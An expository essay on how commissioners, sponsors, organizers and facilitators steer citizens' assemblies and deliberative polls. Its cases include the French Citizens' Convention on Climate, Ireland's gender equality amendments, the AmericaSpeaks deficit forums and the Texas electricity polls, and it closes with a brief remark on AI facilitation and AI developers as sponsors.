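# Facilitator, organizer and sponsor influence in citizens' deliberations, and what it implies when AI facilitates or an AI developer pays

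## What a mini-public is and who runs it

A mini-public is a group of citizens who learn about a public question, discuss it and give a considered judgment. Organizers usually pick the members by lottery so that they resemble the wider population. *Deliberative Mini-Publics* (Farrell, Curato and colleagues, 2019), written by twelve academic specialists trying to stop loose use of the term, defines a mini-public by two features. Its members reach their conclusions after receiving information and discussing it openly, and they form, as far as possible, a representative subset of the public. The political scientist Robert Dahl described a "minipopulus" of this kind in 1989, but Ned Crosby had been running citizens' juries in the United States since 1971 (Escobar and Elstub, *Forms of Mini-publics*, 2017).

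A mini-public is an attempt to find out what people would think about an issue if they had time and good information. An opinion poll records what they think when asked, often about something they have never considered. Governments have adopted mini-publics. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, reports 716 processes in 28 member countries between 1979 and 2023 in *Citizen participation and deliberation*. The *2025 review* (2026) of Germany's assemblies reports that 58 mini-publics began or finished there in 2025.

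Members do the deliberating, but other people decide what they deliberate about, what they read, whom they hear and how they vote.

### The main formats

A citizens' assembly meets over several weekends and produces collective recommendations. The Irish Citizens' Assembly of 2016–2018 brought together about a hundred people on five topics, and the government acted on its recommendations by calling a referendum on the constitution's abortion clause. A citizens' jury goes through the same phases with fewer people in less time. In Melbourne in 2014, for example, 43 residents advised the city on its ten-year financial plan. In a deliberative poll, members answer the same confidential survey before and after deliberating, and the result is their final answers and how these changed, rather than a joint recommendation. South Korea's government used one in 2017 to decide whether to finish two half-built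 nuclear reactors. The 471 participants met for three days and favoured finishing them, and construction resumed.

These cases come from Česnulaitytė's *Models of representative deliberative processes*, an OECD chapter that averages the size and length of each format using data up to 2020. Its figures do not quite match the ranges that Escobar and Elstub give.

| Format | Average in Česnulaitytė | Range in Escobar and Elstub | Output |
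|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly | 90 members, 18.8 days over 47 weeks | 100–160 members, 20–30 days | Detailed collective recommendations |
| Citizens' jury | 34 members, 4.1 days over 5 weeks | 12–26 members, 2–5 days | Collective recommendations or "verdict" |
| Deliberative poll | 226 members, 1.6 consecutive days | 100–500 members, 2–3 days | Individual survey answers, no joint text |

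Much of the gap comes from what each source counts. Česnulaitytė included only processes that public authorities commissioned. This left six assemblies and excluded most deliberative polls, because academics ran most of those as experiments. The jury category also includes Canadian and Australian panels of 36 to 45 people, which are larger than Crosby's original design.

The name of a mini-public is a less reliable guide to its format than the number of participants. British citizens' juries of the late 1990s and early 2000s earned a poor reputation, and Česnulaitytė suggests that this is why British organizers now call many jury-sized events assemblies. DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide*, a handbook from a non-profit institute that promotes the method, uses "citizens' assembly" as the general term and treats "jury", "panel" and "council" as local names for it.

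The difference in output is more substantive. James Fishkin, who devised the deliberative poll, argues against using jury-like bodies for questions of public will. Fishkin writes in *Deliberative Public Consultation via Deliberative Polling* that a group of 25 is too small to test statistically whether it represents the public or whether its changes of opinion are more than noise, and that the push for a joint verdict makes it hard to resist going along with the crowd. Confidential questionnaires relieve that pressure. Fishkin has an obvious interest in the comparison, but the statistical point holds regardless. Farrell and colleagues hold instead that a mini-public should do more than survey its members and should produce a recommendation that includes their reasons, which puts the deliberative poll at the edge of their definition. Česnulaitytė adds that the poll's rigid design leaves participants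 no room to influence the process. Keeping answers confidential also does nothing to protect participants from the influence of whoever wrote the questions.

### One process from start to finish

The commissioner of a mini-public is the body that sets the question and receives the result, such as a city council that wants advice about traffic in its centre. The question and its limits are the remit. "Should the city close its centre to private cars?" and "How should the city cut air pollution in its centre?" would lead members to different evidence and allow different answers. DemocracyNext's *Before the Assembly* advises tying the remit to a defined public problem and phrasing it as a neutral question in plain language. The remit can also change other parts of the process, including who takes part. Ireland's first mini-public, the Constitutional Convention, included politicians as well as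 citizens, but its successor included only citizens. *Gatekeepers or Guardians?* (Saintraint, 2026) attributes the change to the addition of abortion to the agenda, which an independent member of parliament had demanded in return for backing a minority government.

The sponsor pays for the process and is often also the commissioner. DemocracyNext puts the cost between 47,500 US dollars for a small local assembly in Brazil and several million euros for a large national one in France. Much of the money goes to members' compensation and facilitators' fees. The sponsor's budget limits how many people can meet and for how long. The sponsor also pays the organizer, which is the team or firm that designs and runs the process.

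The accepted rule is that the organizer should work at arm's length from the commissioner and have the final say on process. In practice the two can be closer. DemocracyNext's *The Governance of a Citizens’ Assembly*, a template for dividing up the work, puts a joint team of the commissioner's and the organizer's staff in charge of the whole process. That team also appoints the groups that prepare the evidence and watch over the assembly's independence. In Ireland the prime minister appoints the chair and the secretary. Saintraint finds that this sits uneasily with the arm's-length rule, but also reports Irish civil servants' reply that the state already trusts them to run core public institutions and should be able to trust them with this one. Hiring a commercial firm has its own drawbacks, one being that the state never learns to do the job itself.

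The organizer usually sends invitations to a large random sample, often 10,000 to 30,000 people, and then draws the members from those who accept, so that the group matches the population on characteristics such as age, gender and education. In DemocracyNext's template, the organizer runs the draw, while the project team sets the criteria and writes the invitation letter. If the criteria include age and district but not car ownership, for example, the group may have far too few or far too many drivers.

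Members then receive a briefing that sets out the facts and the competing positions. On contentious subjects, an advisory board of experts and stakeholders with differing views oversees the briefing and the choice of witnesses. The board's check that the briefing states each position accurately and fairly is called the balance review. Boards vary considerably in how much power they have, so the phrase "independent advisory board" in a final report does not show whether the board made decisions or only gave advice. DemocracyNext splits the work between a content group of four to eight people, who decide what goes into the information kit, and an oversight group, which approves the kit but meets only two or three times. Accounts of American citizens' juries conflict. Escobar and Elstub describe an outside committee that selects the citizens, develops the information packs and picks the facilitators,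 whereas Barisione (2012), in *Framing a Deliberation. Deliberative Democracy and the Challenge of Framing Processes*, describes the committee in the juries of the Jefferson Center, Crosby's organisation, as purely consultative.

Witnesses present evidence in person and answer questions. Some are invited for their expertise and others to represent an interest, and Farrell and colleagues want organizers to tell members clearly which is which. The content group or advisory board normally draws up the list of witnesses. Members may pick from it, and in many assemblies they can ask for more speakers if they think something is missing. This is a check on the organizer, but people have trouble asking for an argument they have never heard of.

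Between these presentations the members talk in small groups. Farrell and colleagues suggest seven or eight members to a table, with a trained facilitator (some studies say "moderator") at each table to run the discussion. Members of the assemblies in British Columbia, Ontario and the Netherlands thought they learned most in these groups. The facilitator's formal job is to give everyone a fair chance to speak and to stop anyone from dominating. The facilitator also makes many small decisions that no plan can fix in advance, such as whom to call on next, which remark to follow up, when to move on and how to sum up what the table has said.

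Members of an assembly or a jury usually draft recommendations over several rounds, and DemocracyNext's *During the Assembly* recommends showing drafts to the commissioner for comments on their clarity. Members should keep the final say over the wording, though Farrell and colleagues note that in some assemblies the secretariat, the organizer's support staff, writes the report. Members then vote on the recommendations. DemocracyNext's threshold for including a recommendation is 75 to 80 per cent support, while Česnulaitytė finds that assemblies most commonly use a simple majority and often attach a minority report. A proposal with 65 per cent support would pass by simple majority but miss DemocracyNext's threshold, so whoever sets the threshold before the vote has some say in the outcome. In a deliberative poll, the people who write the questionnaire control the wording, and they finish it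 before the members arrive.

The final stage is uptake, which is what the commissioner does with the recommendations. Good practice is for the commissioner to commit publicly, in advance, to responding to each one. Farrell and colleagues warn that without this commitment, a sponsor can take up the recommendations it likes and ignore the rest.

### Unavoidable influence and steering

All of these tasks influence the result, and no design removes that influence. *Framing and power in public deliberation with climate change* (Blue and Dale, 2016), by a social scientist and a professional practitioner who worked on citizens' panels in Alberta, argues that no input into a deliberation is neutral, because facts and arguments come with values attached. Two of the Alberta panels dealt with climate change. One treated it as a matter of energy and cutting emissions, the other as a matter of water and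 adaptation. Neither framing is dishonest, but Blue and Dale argue that such a choice largely determines which experts speak and which solutions are open for discussion. Abolishing a role does not help either. In the planning cell, a German format, small groups talk without facilitators, and Česnulaitytė points out that nothing then stops the more confident members from taking over.

Somebody has to choose the question and decide when the evidence session ends, so it makes little sense to object to influence as such. The objectionable part is steering, which is the part of the result that depends on who did the task and what that person thought about the issue. The test for steering is whether the result would change if an equally competent person with other views did the same task.

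Each part of that question is needed. Competence must be equal because a clumsy facilitator who lets two loud members fill the hour will get a different result from a skilled one, whatever their views. The replacement must have different views because swapping in a like-minded colleague would reveal nothing. The task must also stay the same. A council may choose to ask about traffic rather than schools, and the question is then whether an official who opposed car-free streets, told to write a fair remit on traffic, would have written one that led to a different answer.

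The test does not depend on intention. A briefing author who believes the text is balanced can still tilt it. In *Deliberative Procedures as Social Technology*, Anicker (2023) similarly argues that deliberative procedures are a technology for shaping opinions, and that researchers should judge them by their effects, not their designers' stated aims. Anicker particularly doubts that moderators only secure equal and fair participation, the role that theory assigns them.

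The substitution test is more demanding than the usual evaluation criteria. The OECD's *Evaluation Guidelines for Representative Deliberative Processes* list what an evaluator should look for, including an unbiased question, facilitation that is neutral on the issue, and no interference by experts or steering-group members beyond their set roles. Evaluators check these points by surveying members, reading documents and watching sessions. These methods will reveal an official who intrudes on a drafting group, but they are much less likely to reveal that a witness list omits a position nobody in the room knows about, since everyone kept to their role and the members may well be satisfied.

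Applying the test properly requires a comparison, which is easier to make for some tasks than for others. A large mini-public has many tables with different facilitators, so researchers can check whether the tables diverge. But it has only one remit, and hardly anyone pays for the same assembly twice to see what a rival's question would have produced. A change in members' opinions cannot replace the comparison because, as Anicker notes, the same change may reflect learning or mere adjustment to the group's majority.

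Companies that develop AI models have asked members of the public how those models should behave, so one company can be the commissioner, sponsor and subject of the same discussion. Language models have also started to run small-group discussions. DemocracyNext lists digital tools that summarise what a group has said and draw recommendations from it, which facilitators or secretariats used to do. If a single model runs every table, researchers can no longer compare facilitators across tables.

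## Setting the question and answering the recommendations

The commissioner of a mini-public decides what the members may discuss and, after they finish, what to do with their recommendations. A commissioner that wants a particular policy can get it by asking a question that steers members towards it, or by asking an open question and carrying out only the recommendations it likes.

### What a remit can settle in advance

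A narrow remit gives members time to master a subject, but the commissioner then picks which part of a problem they look at. A broad remit restricts members less, but it tends to produce a long list of proposals from which the commissioner can choose. In 2004 British Columbia's government asked 160 citizens for a reform of the province's electoral system and promised to put their proposal directly to voters. In 2019 the French government asked 150 citizens how the country should cut its greenhouse gas emissions, and got 149 proposals. *Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat* (Pech and Pisani-Ferry, 2020) finds the two governments' promises comparable, but British Columbia's government was to receive a single proposal, so it had less room to choose which recommendations to adopt.

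Commissioners also choose between an open question and a set of options. South Korea's government asked its deliberative poll whether to finish two reactors, so it knew every possible answer beforehand. Set options do no harm if they include what people want, but members choosing between two routes for a bypass cannot recommend a railway. An open question can also contain an assumption. A panel asked how a city should expand its airport has no obvious way to say that it shouldn't. South Australia's 2016 jury on nuclear waste could refuse outright because its question asked under what circumstances, "if any", the state could take other countries' waste.

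Many climate assemblies have a remit that sets the goal and asks how to reach it. Pfeffer (2026), in *Do Minipublics Enhance Effective Democratic Decision-Making?*, reports a comparison of about 490 recommendations with government policy at the time. The recommendations came from assemblies in Austria, France, Germany, Scotland, the United Kingdom and the city of Berlin. About 67 per cent went further than the government, and one fell short. Pfeffer points out that people whom a government asks for "solutions" are unlikely to recommend doing less. Members may also have been bolder because they had heard the evidence, or because they did not have to win an election. To separate these explanations, researchers would need a second assembly whose remit asked whether the climate targets were too strict.

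Exclusions are the hardest part of a remit for an outsider to judge. Some are written into the terms of reference, but others arise later, when the organizer divides a broad subject into sessions and working groups, as happened in France.

### The French Citizens' Convention on Climate

President Macron announced the convention in April 2019, after months of protests by the Gilets Jaunes (Yellow Vests), set off partly by a planned rise in the carbon tax. In his letter, the prime minister asked for measures to cut emissions by at least 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". The members met for seven sessions over nine months, and the process cost 6.7 million euros. About thirty social scientists observed it, and many of them co-wrote *"Co-construction" in deliberative democracy* (Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues, 2022).

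The prime minister had nominated the two co-chairs of the governance committee, which narrowed the broad remit by dividing the members into groups on housing, transport, food, consumption, and work and production. These topics all concern how people use energy. Giraudet and colleagues found that this left energy supply largely unaddressed, including the role of nuclear power, which generates most of France's electricity. Supporters and opponents of nuclear power could both complain about the omission, so it is unclear which side it favored. But a committee with other priorities could easily have added a group on energy supply, and the members would then have had to take a position.

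The members themselves dropped the carbon tax. In the first session, 72 of the 136 people who answered the researchers' survey supported increasing it. During the second, a few members angrily interrupted a plenary discussion with economists, saying that they were not there to make up for the government's failings on the tax. The convention never returned to increasing it. In the last session, 57 per cent of those voting favoured waiting five years before discussing an increase. Giraudet and colleagues treat the episode as evidence that members could change the agenda. But they mention no vote on dropping the subject, and a few people seem to have ended a debate that about half the members had some interest in having.

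Macron had promised that the convention's proposals would go "without filter" to a vote in parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. In return, members had to write proposals that the state could put into effect as they stood. Pech and Pisani-Ferry credit the promise with much of the members' dedication, though they are not neutral judges, since Pech co-chaired the governance committee and Pisani-Ferry advised him. Only 8 per cent of the original panel dropped out or lost their place.

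Taken literally, the promise covered only the delivery of the proposals to parliament, which remained free to vote them down. In a Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat text, the members said they understood it to mean that the government would pass on their proposals without rewording or adapting them. In June 2020 Macron accepted 146 of the 149 and used three "jokers" to refuse a change to the constitution's preamble, a 4 per cent tax on dividends and a lower speed limit on motorways. The government then reworked the proposals into its own bill, which parliament debated. Parliament might well have weakened the proposals anyway, but the government had already partly filtered them.

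The members might have avoided this by requesting a referendum on their measures, which the prime minister's letter allowed if the president agreed. They rejected the idea for the ordinary legislative measures by majorities of 60 to 80 per cent. Some thought that the public would be less informed than they were or would simply vote for or against Macron, and many dreaded having to campaign. They did ask for referendums on two changes to the constitution. Macron vetoed one and could not get the parliamentary support he needed for the other.

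Observers disagree about how much of the convention's work survived. *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens’ Convention for Climate* (Courant, 2021) gave an early, pessimistic estimate, as did the campaigning organisation European Alternatives. *Policy Impact of the French Citizens’ Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025) found that considerably more had survived.

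| Source | Adopted as proposed | Adopted in modified form |
|---|---|---|
| Macron's commitment, June 2020 | 146 of 149 accepted | – |
| Courant | 10% | 37% |
| European Alternatives | 15 proposals (about 10%) | – |
| Averchenkova and colleagues | 20% | 51% |

Part of the spread probably comes from timing, since a study in 2025 could include measures that took years to arrive. The results also depend on how half-measures are counted. The convention's main request on one commuting allowance was to make it general. Parliament instead raised the amount from 400 to 500 euros, and Réseau Action Climat, a network of French climate groups, objected that the allowance reached fewer than 1 per cent of employees. One person could reasonably count this as a modified adoption and another as a refusal. A simple count also gives minor and major proposals the same weight. In its assessment of the bill,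 the government estimated that the measures would achieve between half and two-thirds of the cut set in the remit, and France's High Council on Climate suggested that even this was too optimistic.

The members gave their own rating at an eighth session in February 2021, after the government had submitted the bill and before parliament debated it. On a scale from 0 to 10, they gave the government's response an average of 3.3. They gave it 2.5 for how far it would let France reach the 40 per cent target in a spirit of social justice. About 20 of the 96 valid ballots on the first question were zeros, and a similar block of zeros appeared in many other votes, however well the government had followed the measure. Giraudet and colleagues suspect these were protest votes. Without the zeros, the average on the first question would still have been only about 4.2. The members rated citizens' assemblies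 in general much higher, giving them 7.6 for their potential to improve French democracy.

### The Irish Citizens' Assembly on Gender Equality

In Ireland the government changed an assembly's wording and put its own version to the voters. The Citizens' Assembly on Gender Equality, with 99 members and a chair, made 45 recommendations in 2021, three of them on constitutional changes. Article 41.2 of the constitution, which dates from 1937, credits woman's "life within the home" with supporting the common good. It commits the state to "endeavour to ensure" that economic necessity does not force mothers to take jobs and neglect their duties at home. The assembly wanted to replace this with gender-neutral language obliging the state to take "reasonable measures" to support care in the home and the wider community. It also wanted constitutional protection for families not based on marriage, and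 an explicit reference to gender equality and non-discrimination.

A parliamentary committee proposed a care clause in 2022 that kept the "reasonable measures" and covered care outside the home. The government's amendment of December 2023 instead recognised the care that "members of a family" give one another and said that the state "shall strive to support" it. It omitted the wider community and placed a duty on the state hardly stronger than the "endeavour" of 1937. A government has an understandable reason to prefer the weaker verb, because judges could hold it to a firmer one, but this was the part of the recommendation that would have cost money. The family amendment stayed closer to the assembly's intention, though it relied on a new and undefined term, "durable relationships". The government left out the equality clause.

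On 8 March 2024 voters rejected both amendments, the one on the family by 67.7 per cent and the one on care by 73.9 per cent, the largest No vote in any Irish referendum. Nobody voted on the assembly's own care clause, so the result does not by itself show that the assembly misjudged the public. Some opponents, including the legal rights organisation Free Legal Advice Centres and several disability campaigners, thought that the government's version promised too little and left care to families. Others voted No to keep the existing reference to mothers, and would presumably have rejected the assembly's wording too. The government had altered the care amendment more than the family one, and it lost more heavily, but this is only weak evidence that the changes lost votes, because the two amendments dealt with different subjects.

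The assembly had disbanded in 2021, so its members had no collective way of saying whether they still recognised their proposal.

### Which recommendations survive

Two famous cases cannot show how commissioners usually behave. The broadest evidence comes from *Cherry-picking participation* (Font, Smith and colleagues, 2017), which followed 571 proposals from 39 local processes in three Spanish regions. The sample includes participatory budgets (in which residents decide how to spend part of a council's money), planning exercises and advisory councils as well as one-off consultations, so the findings apply to mini-publics only by analogy. Roughly a third of the proposals survived intact, a third survived partly or with changes, and the councils dropped the rest.

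Support inside the town hall best predicted whether a proposal was implemented. Font and colleagues estimate that a proposal had a 46 per cent chance of full implementation if the governing politicians and the responsible officials all fully agreed with it, against 17 per cent otherwise. Proposals that broke with existing practice had a 26 per cent chance, compared with 42 per cent for the others. Expensive proposals were less likely to be implemented, while outside funding improved a proposal's chances. The town's size, wealth and experience with participation made no detectable difference.

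These estimates need some caution because the researchers relied partly on interviews held several years later, and an official may well remember having liked a proposal that the council went on to carry out. That would exaggerate the importance of support. Proposals also did better when they came from processes with facilitators, outside consultants and good information. This may be because a well-run process produces more convincing proposals, or because a council that pays for one already meant to act on the results.

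A high rate of adoption can also mislead because it may include proposals that would have been carried out without any public participation. Font and colleagues think this is probably true of many of the successful proposals to councils. Pfeffer and Newig, in *Citizens’ Assemblies Can Lead to More Ambitious Climate Policy Decisions*, traced whether each recommendation from the six climate assemblies had caused a policy decision, given what the government already planned. Only the French and Berlin assemblies had any such effect. In Pfeffer's comparison, about 27 per cent of all recommendations roughly matched existing policy. A commissioner can accept these without changing its plans and still announce a high rate of uptake.

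By this measure the French convention was the most influential of the six, despite its members' rating of 3.3. Both results can be right, because the members compared the government's response with what Macron had promised, while Pfeffer and Newig compared it with what would have happened without a convention. Averchenkova and colleagues also found that some of the convention's recommendations had not been part of the established political debate before it met. The government favored recommendations for incentives over those for regulation, and responded better to detailed recommendations than to vague ones.

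Pfeffer and Newig attribute the French convention's influence to a willing government, a strong promise, a remit to draft legislation, heavy public attention and repeated follow-up meetings. These occurred together in one country, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributed. They attribute the German assembly's lack of influence to its having no formal ties to government or parliament, and to its late timing given the aim of influencing coalition talks after an election. Pfeffer and Newig assume in *Political embedding of climate assemblies* that politicians use assemblies strategically, and they advise designers to plan for this and even to welcome some of it. This advice is realistic, but it gives politicians more say over a process that is supposed to be independent of them.

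### Safeguards and the freedom to refuse

The most common safeguard is a public commitment, made in advance, to respond to the recommendations. For its second national assembly, the Irish government promised to answer every recommendation and to give a timetable for a referendum on any constitutional change it accepted. This promise was weaker than Macron's but much easier to keep. Courant describes the French convention as a cautionary tale about a state promising what it cannot deliver. Pech and Pisani-Ferry would like the commissioner's obligations written into law so that people could enforce them in court.

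A response is more useful if it gives reasons for each refusal. Macron gave reasons for his three vetoes, arguing for example that the dividend tax would make France less competitive, so anyone who disagreed could say why. But most of the convention's losses came later, when proposals he had officially accepted were reworded. A duty to give reasons therefore has to cover alterations as well as refusals. Otherwise a government could list a reworded clause, like the Irish one on care, as accepted without explaining the change.

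Members can be given a right to widen the remit. In *Reflections from the Chair*, Ni Shuilleabhain (2026), who chaired Ireland's assembly on biodiversity loss, recounts adding a session on the rights of nature because members asked for one, although the government had chosen the assembly's topic. This depended on a cooperative chair. In the French convention, members' requests to hear from particular experts sometimes went unmet. A rule allowing a set share of members to add a subject to the programme would be a firmer guarantee, and it would also have given supporters of the carbon tax a way to bring it back. The commissioner could still ignore what members conclude about an added subject.

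Follow-up sessions let members judge the government's response while there is still time to change it. At the French session, the convention's technical and legal advisers first reported how faithfully the government had followed each measure, and the members then held 58 votes. If Ireland had held a similar session before the government fixed the wording of its care amendment, voters would have known whether the assembly supported it. The biodiversity assembly's terms of reference instead required its recommendations to go to a cross-party parliamentary committee, which backed all of them. The government then supported all but ten, though this support did not commit it to carrying them out.

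Voters do not elect the members of a mini-public and cannot remove them. Pech and Pisani-Ferry therefore argue that an assembly can only advise and that elected representatives must have the last word. In Giraudet and colleagues' summary, the philosopher Cristina Lafont goes further and warns that relying heavily on such assemblies would be an illegitimate shortcut around the wider public. A French survey from late 2020 gives the worry some support. Of those who had heard of the convention, 74 per cent doubted that its members were representative, even though majorities of more than 65 per cent liked each of the measures it had proposed for a referendum.

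There is also a practical argument for this freedom. A government that can refuse recommendations can more easily ask an assembly an open question, while one that had to carry out whatever the assembly recommended would be tempted to ask only questions to which it could accept any answer.

An authority that rejects or changes a proposal should still explain why in public. Font and colleagues consider this explanation crucial, though they accept that the authority may have sound reasons for its decision. The democratic case for refusal also depends on voters being able to remove the commissioner, and they cannot remove a company that commissions a deliberation about its own AI models.

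## Funders with a stake and hired organizers

Foundations and companies also pay for public deliberations, sometimes on questions that affect their cause or their income. Such a sponsor has little need to interfere in the discussions, since it can choose the subject and hire an organizer that hopes for more work. In 2010 a foundation that campaigns against public debt helped pay for forums on the American deficit. In the 1990s electricity companies in Texas paid for polls on which power sources they should invest in.

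### The AmericaSpeaks budget forums

On Saturday 26 June 2010, about 3,000 people in 19 American cities spent the day discussing the federal deficit at an event called "Our Budget, Our Economy". The organizer, a non-profit called AmericaSpeaks, then took the results to President Obama's commission on the deficit. Participants signed up themselves, although AmericaSpeaks also recruited from underrepresented groups, so this was not a mini-public selected by lottery.

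The MacArthur Foundation's *Americans Come Together to Send Strong Message to Congress about Fiscal Future* lists the Peterson, Kellogg and MacArthur foundations as funders. Peter G. Peterson, a retired financier, writes in his foundation's *2012–2014 Progress Report* (2024) that he started it in 2008 to face the threat of the country's long-term debt.

The task fitted that concern, since each table tried to agree on a package of measures that would cut the 2025 deficit by 1.2 trillion dollars, about half of the projected total. Participants received a workbook of 42 options for cutting spending or raising taxes. Esterling, Fung and Lee (2010), who evaluated the event in *The Difference that Deliberation Makes*, note that the workbook had no option of accepting higher deficits, though tables could add their own ideas or miss the target.

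Five days before the forums, the economist Dean Baker, co-director of the Center for Economic and Policy Research, a progressive think tank, called them a "propaganda exercise" in *America Speaks Back* (Baker, 2010). He predicted that most participants would choose big cuts to Social Security (the public pension) and Medicare (the public health insurance for older people). He complained mainly about omissions from the guidebook, which would not tell readers that the collapse of the housing bubble was going to add more than 3 trillion dollars to the debt, or that the average hourly wage would buy 20 per cent more by 2025, which might make a small tax rise easier to accept.

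Baker also thought that the guidebook neglected the role of high medical costs. This was at least partly unfair. The Campaign for America's Future's *In Deficit Town Meetings People Reject America Speaks Stacked Deck* is hostile to the forums, but concedes that the background materials blamed the whole health system for the rising cost of the public programmes. It objects instead that the health options people could vote on were all cuts of various sizes. This complaint is more serious, because explaining the problem fairly does little good if participants can't vote for one of the solutions.

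About 30 policy experts, from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the left-leaning Economic Policy Institute, had advised on the materials. An analyst from the institute who commented on drafts wrote in HuffPost (2010) that the documents were not what the analyst would have written but gave valuable context and a wide, if incomplete, range of options. The committee also included Barbara Kennelly, the president of a group that defends Social Security. Four days before the event, Common Dreams' press release *Peterson's "Rigged" Drive to Cut Social Security* (2010) featured Kennelly as one of the critics, so being listed as an adviser evidently does not mean approving of the event.

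### What the participants concluded

The votes did not match Baker's prediction. According to AmericaSpeaks' interim report to Congress, *Finding Common Ground on Our Fiscal Future* (2010), 85 per cent of participants supported cutting defence spending and 54 per cent supported an extra tax on incomes above a million dollars. On Social Security, 60 per cent wanted high earners to pay the payroll tax on more of their income, and no cut in benefits won a majority. But 61 per cent wanted to cut health spending by at least 5 per cent. Only 47 per cent of the tables reached the target.

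AmericaSpeaks first announced that 52 per cent supported raising the retirement age to 69, then corrected this to 39 per cent after finding that the voting software had counted some people twice. The interim report describes the order of preferences as essentially unchanged. This is true but plays down the error, because the correction removed the majority for the only benefit cut that had one.

The political scientists Benjamin Page and Lawrence Jacobs had also warned that Peterson's foundation might unduly influence the briefing and the agenda. Karpowitz and Raphael (2014), in *Introduction to Deliberation, democracy, and civic forums*, conclude that such fears "were not borne out". Esterling and colleagues' surveys from before and after the event are less reassuring. The table shows the percentage of each group that raised or lowered its support for a measure. "Neutrals" neither supported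 nor opposed that measure at the start.

| Measure | Liberals: raised / lowered | Neutrals: raised / lowered | Conservatives: raised / lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow the growth of programmes such as Social Security and Medicare | 28 / 19 | 49 / 30 | 27 / 18 |
| Cut defence | 19 / 8 | 68 / 13 | 39 / 9 |
| Cut other programmes by 5% | 32 / 26 | 47 / 32 | 21 / 19 |
| Raise taxes on the very wealthy | 7 / 12 | 48 / 24 | 24 / 12 |
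| Raise taxes on the middle class too | 21 / 28 | 33 / 41 | 28 / 13 |
| Introduce a federal sales tax | 18 / 39 | 23 / 48 | 19 / 19 |

All three groups moved towards supporting slower growth in Social Security and Medicare spending, the change Baker had feared. Esterling and colleagues suggest that the shared task of reducing the deficit may have strongly influenced shifts like this. But liberals and neutrals turned against a sales tax and a middle-class tax rise, which would both have reduced the deficit, so the task did not override everything else. The average for all participants moved only a little on any measure. Nobody held a parallel forum with a different task, so it is impossible to say how many participants would have changed their minds anyway.

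A later field experiment in these forums could not test the sponsor's influence either. AmericaSpeaks had assigned seats at random, so some liberals sat mostly with conservatives and others with fellow liberals. *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization* (Esterling, Fung and Lee, 2019) analysed 2,793 participants at 339 tables. People tended to move towards the views of those at their table, without the drift to extremes that psychologists usually find in small groups. The design only works if every table receives the same information, so the researchers could not detect a push from the guidebook or the target by comparing tables, because it would have moved them all together.

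The outcome also doesn't prove that the process could resist a funder's influence. CEPR (2010) attributed the result to efforts by progressive groups such as MoveOn to get their supporters into the meetings. In the six largest cities, 33 per cent of participants called themselves liberal, compared with 18 per cent in a telephone survey of the same cities and 28 per cent in a different survey. An excess of liberal participants may have partly offset a slant in the materials.

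Among participants, 73 per cent agreed that the meeting was fair and favoured no particular view, but they were not necessarily well informed. CEPR's *Poll Finds AmericaSpeaks Participants Poorly Informed About the Deficit and Economy* (2010) reports that 84 per cent of the 74 people polled as they left the event wrongly believed that the country already had large deficits just before the recession. The poll was small and run by Baker's own organisation, but the size of those earlier deficits matters to the argument over how urgent the cuts were.

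### The Texas electricity polls

In the mid-1990s, Texas required its electricity companies to consult customers when planning how to meet future demand. Between 1996 and 1998, eight of them paid for deliberative polls in which customers compared new fossil-fuel plants, renewable energy, energy conservation and buying power from elsewhere. The companies had a stake in the results because these were their own investments.

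The companies shared control of the materials with advisory groups. In *When the People Speak* (2009), Fishkin, who helped run the polls, says these groups reviewed the briefing and the questionnaire. The groups included consumer advocates, environmentalists, large customers and supporters of different energy sources. The state's utility commissioners, who had to approve the companies' plans, attended the events and answered questions.

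On average across the eight polls, the share of customers willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52 to 84 per cent, and for energy conservation from 43 to 73 per cent. But in the early polls, fewer people named renewables as their first choice after deliberating than before, and more named conservation. Reporting the answers to only one of these questions could be quite misleading.

The companies added renewable energy to their plans, and in 1999 the legislature required 2,000 megawatts of new renewable capacity within ten years. Texas later became the leading American state for wind power. Karpowitz and Raphael count Texas's energy policy among those that citizen forums helped shape. The polls were probably one cause among several, since Texas also had plenty of wind and developers could claim a federal tax credit.

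People sometimes cite Texas as proof that companies can sponsor a fair deliberation about their own business. The opponents' role in the materials is good evidence for this. The result is weaker evidence, because a regulated utility can usually recover approved costs from its customers, so their willingness to pay higher bills is not bad news for the company. A poll likely to find that the company should earn less would have been a harder test.

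### Looking for a lean across many events

The legal scholar Richard Posner suspected that supporters of deliberation wanted particular policies rather than more democracy, while Baker suspected that AmericaSpeaks was serving a conservative funder. A hidden agenda is hard to detect in a single event, but a long series might reveal one. In *Is Deliberation Neutral?*, Gastil, Bacci and Dollinger (2010) reasoned that if organizers had effective hidden agendas, opinion would keep shifting in the same direction from one event to the next.

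They tested this on 65 survey statements from deliberative polls in the United States, Britain, Australia, Denmark and elsewhere. Trained coders who did not know the hypotheses rated each statement on several scales, such as how liberal or conservative it was. The researchers then calculated the change in support for each statement, so a rise from 36 to 51 per cent counted as +15. A positive correlation between a statement's liberal rating and its change in support would mean that deliberation tended to move people to the left.

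The correlation was practically zero (0.02). People shifted modestly towards cosmopolitan statements, which treat issues as crossing national borders (0.21), and there were weaker signs of a shift towards egalitarian (0.17) and collectivist ones (0.11). The collectivist result is doubtful, because Gastil and colleagues report a p-value of 0.09, but a correlation of 0.11 across 65 items should give a p-value of about 0.19. The cosmopolitan shift was stronger among the 25 statements about facts (0.43). It could reflect bias in the briefings, or people could have learned something about other countries.

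The sample was also too small to detect weak effects reliably, and it included only statements on which opinion had changed significantly, because the polls' organizers had published no others. Opposite tendencies may have cancelled each other out. Statements of fact showed some movement to the left and policy recommendations some movement to the right, though neither result was statistically significant.

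The test can detect an organizer who always favors the same political side, but not one who gives each client the result it wants. If a trade union paid for one event and an employers' federation for the next, and both got the answer they hoped for, the average shift would be zero. To find this bias, researchers would have to code each question by which answer the sponsor wanted, not by which answer is left or right, and include events whose results the sponsor never published.

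### Organizers who need the next contract

Organizers have reason to please their clients even if nobody asks them to. *21st Century Town Hall Meetings in the 1990s and 2000s* credits AmericaSpeaks and its trademarked meeting format with part of the rapid growth of public participation in the United States. "Deliberative Poll" is also a registered trademark. A trademark can protect a method from careless imitators, but it also makes the method a product its owner can sell.

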